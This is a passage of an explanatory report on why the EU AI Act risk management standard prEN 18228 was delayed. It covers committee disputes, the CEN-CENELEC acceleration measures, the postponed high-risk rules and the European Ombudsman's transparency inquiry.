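| October 2025 | Their technical boards adopt measures to speed up the work |
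| December 2025 | The working group finishes prEN 18228 |
| 7 May 2026 | The public enquiry opens |
| September to November 2026 | Germany collects comments on a bilingual edition |
| 30 March 2027 | Forecast publication |

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened an inquiry into the standard-setting process, dates the request for the standard to May 2023. The Act was still a draft then, and by the time it entered into force, the committee had only a year left to finish the standard.

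Sebastian Hallensleben's slides show that the enquiry dates slipped. In May 2025, Hallensleben expected most enquiries to start from the third quarter of that year (*Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*, 2025). The autumn slides, which describe an enquiry that opened on 30 October as under way, moved most of them to between November 2025 and February 2026. They also have a question mark after August 2026, when the high-risk rules were supposed to apply. prEN 18228 missed the new window too, by more than two months.

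CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced how the enquiry ended. If national bodies had the same twelve weeks they had for the quality management draft, voting closed around 30 July 2026. Finland's standards body, SFS, wanted comments by 9 July, according to its *prEN 18228* (2026).

Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft in English in June, but withdrew that edition and on 11 September issued another in German and English, with comments open until 11 November. DIN gives no reason. Its project page lists both editions under the same reference, prEN 18228:2026, so the second is probably a translation and not a new draft. Germans who waited for it may have sent their comments after the European vote had closed.

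The March 2027 forecast dates from mid-2026, before the vote could have finished, so it doesn't reflect the result.

### What the risk draft went through

In December 2025, ETUC's newsletter reported that the working group was going through more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on the risk management draft. Experts can make these requests when they disagree with an editor's proposed answer to a comment and want the group to look at it again. The newsletter does not describe what the requests were about.

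The group was also reviewing the annexes and clarifying which organisations the standard applies to. The older scope covered organisations and individuals that provide, use or are affected by AI. The May 2026 draft covers only organisations that provide AI systems.

To save time, the group had earlier set aside contributions to a risk catalogue and planned to return to them in 2026. An undated information sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official website on standards and quality, lists a checklist for AI risk management as still in development, which may be the same project. For now, the draft has an annex of about five pages with examples of hazards. A fuller catalogue could help a small company notice a hazard it would otherwise miss, such as a hiring tool that misreads career breaks, but it would not necessarily help the company decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable.

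At least part of the last delay arose after the experts had finished drafting, since five months passed before the enquiry started. In November 2025, the Commission had told the committee that before the enquiry it would check whether each standard it had requested was fit to become a harmonised standard. According to ETUC, the group had submitted the risk draft for this check by February 2026. An early check could still save time overall if it prevents the Commission from refusing a finished standard.

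### The explanations for the delay

Hallensleben's autumn slides give the fullest account from inside the committee. Some of the difficulties he lists come from the subject, since the committee is writing standards at the frontier of research and has to make them fit together even though safety and security engineers work in different ways. Participants also interpret the AI Act differently and disagree about what a standard needs before the Commission can accept it. More bluntly, he lists "attempts to re-negotiate the AI Act through standards" and writes that some stakeholders put their own interests above the need to compromise and reach a timely consensus.

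He names nobody and gives no examples. Such attempts could come from a company arguing for a looser clause than the law allows, or from a campaign group trying to recover a duty that the legislators dropped. For example, an earlier version of the risk draft required providers to consult affected people, which resembles the European Parliament's unsuccessful amendment on involving stakeholders. There is no public evidence that anyone in the committee objected to it for that reason. As chair, Hallensleben has seen the disputes first-hand, but he also has some reason to blame the participants rather than the way the committee was run.

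According to ETUC, Commission representatives at the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 instead linked the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. A committee with about 200 direct members can still lack people to draft technical requirements, which is harder than attending meetings. The standard on datasets, for example, needed more contributions, according to the same newsletter.

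In its February 2025 review, the European Commission found problems that more expertise might have prevented. It told the Ombudsman that the main ones were the level of detail of the technical requirements, the way the standards worked together, and their structure and scope. It did not mention that it had contributed to the delay itself by requesting the standards before the law was final, issuing an amended request in 2025, and adding the check before the enquiry.

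Smith's account overlaps with both. In a 2025 post, he blamed the delay on the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. He also wrote that the EU had asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, he later described controversies over working methods, participation rules and governance.

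Smith also shows that late standards are common in EU product law. The revision of a cement standard has taken more than a decade. The cybersecurity standard for radio equipment arrived so late that nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment. So the AI standards might well have been late even without unusual conflict in the committee.

Hallensleben, the Commission and Smith do not name disagreement over acceptance criteria as a cause, though it is reasonable to suspect it because the experts had few methods for setting acceptable risks to fundamental rights. Drafts on other subjects were also late. In December 2025 a working group was redrafting the cybersecurity standard after a Commission review, and in February 2026 the drafts on bias and datasets were not due to reach the Commission until June. Causes that affected the whole committee would be enough to explain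 the delay to prEN 18228. The subjects of the 400 requests might show whether disagreement over acceptance criteria added to the delay, but they are not public.

### The October 2025 measures

At their meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains the two main changes. A small drafting group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. A draft that passed its enquiry vote would skip the Formal Vote, a second ballot normally held before publication. The announcement does not name the six drafts, so it is unclear whether prEN 18228 was one of them.

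Skipping the second vote could have the larger effect on how the standard treats acceptable risk. If a draft passes the enquiry, the committee will address the comments only in the next version, which it will start preparing straight after publication. Suppose a consumer group asks for a requirement that providers consult the people a system affects, and a national body asks for a maximum error rate in admissions tools. If prEN 18228 passes, the first edition will probably include neither change, however good the arguments are. A national body that wants a change in the first edition therefore has a reason to vote against the draft.

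The measures were contentious within the committee. Smith describes "heated debates" among the experts and a tension between meeting the legal deadline and producing sound standards with broad consensus. Hallensleben's slides describe standardisation as having two products, the visible documents and an invisible consensus of "all relevant stakeholders". The consensus gives the documents their legitimacy, so losing it would weaken that legitimacy.

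CEN and CENELEC replied that every draft would still go through its working group and a public enquiry, and that the measures were temporary. Hallensleben expected that changing the procedure would leave more time to build consensus. That is plausible where the change removes an administrative step, but less convincing for the small drafting group, since most experts could only comment on a nearly finished text.

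### The quality management standard

prEN 18286, the quality management standard, shows how long the remaining steps can take. Smith gives the dates of its enquiry as 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The draft failed. According to ETUC, too few national members voted for it, and it also fell short of the threshold weighted by population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with the requests for reconsideration.

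The draft could not skip the second vote because it had failed the enquiry. That vote closed in June 2026, and Lumenova AI, a software vendor, dates the approval to 12 July. The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal in October, so the vendor of a hiring tool can now rely on a harmonised standard for its quality management system, but not yet for its criteria for acceptable risk.

EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the opening of the enquiry to approval, despite the failed vote. At the same pace, prEN 18228 would be approved in mid-January 2027, so the March forecast leaves some room even if its first vote failed. The comparison is rough, because EN 18286, which covers quality management, could reuse clauses from ISO/IEC 42001.

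### New dates for the high-risk rules

The missing standards also affected the law. Most high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of harmonised standards and other support. This would have given companies that wanted the duties to start later an incentive to slow the committee's work. There is no evidence that anyone slowed it for this reason.

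The Council gave final approval to the amending law at the end of June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), about five weeks before the first deadline. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and education by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned.

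If CEN and CENELEC publish the risk standard on 30 March 2027, about eight months will remain before the first of these dates. The Commission will still have to assess the final text and cite it. That took until October for a quality management standard approved in July. A similar wait would leave providers about five months with a cited standard, which is not long for a company that has to set its criteria before it tests its system. The company could start from the draft, but might have to redo some work if the text changes.

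The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it might issue guidance to fill gaps caused by the delay. It was not planning to write its own common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, relying on *James Elliott Construction*, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The group concluded that the Commission must therefore ensure an open process for writing them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents.

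The European Commission replied that a standard has legal effects only after it is cited, so drafts and minutes are not part of EU law. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to standards committees. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their technical knowledge. That is a fair reason not to exclude those companies, though it is only a weak argument against publishing whom the experts work for.

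In April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting between her staff and the Commission's to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026).

The European Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

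Published minutes could help outsiders judge whether the committee lacked expertise, as the Commission believes, or lost more time to members who would not compromise. For now, the Commission accepts a duty to disclose harmonised standards only after they become part of EU law, which is too late for anyone to comment on that edition.
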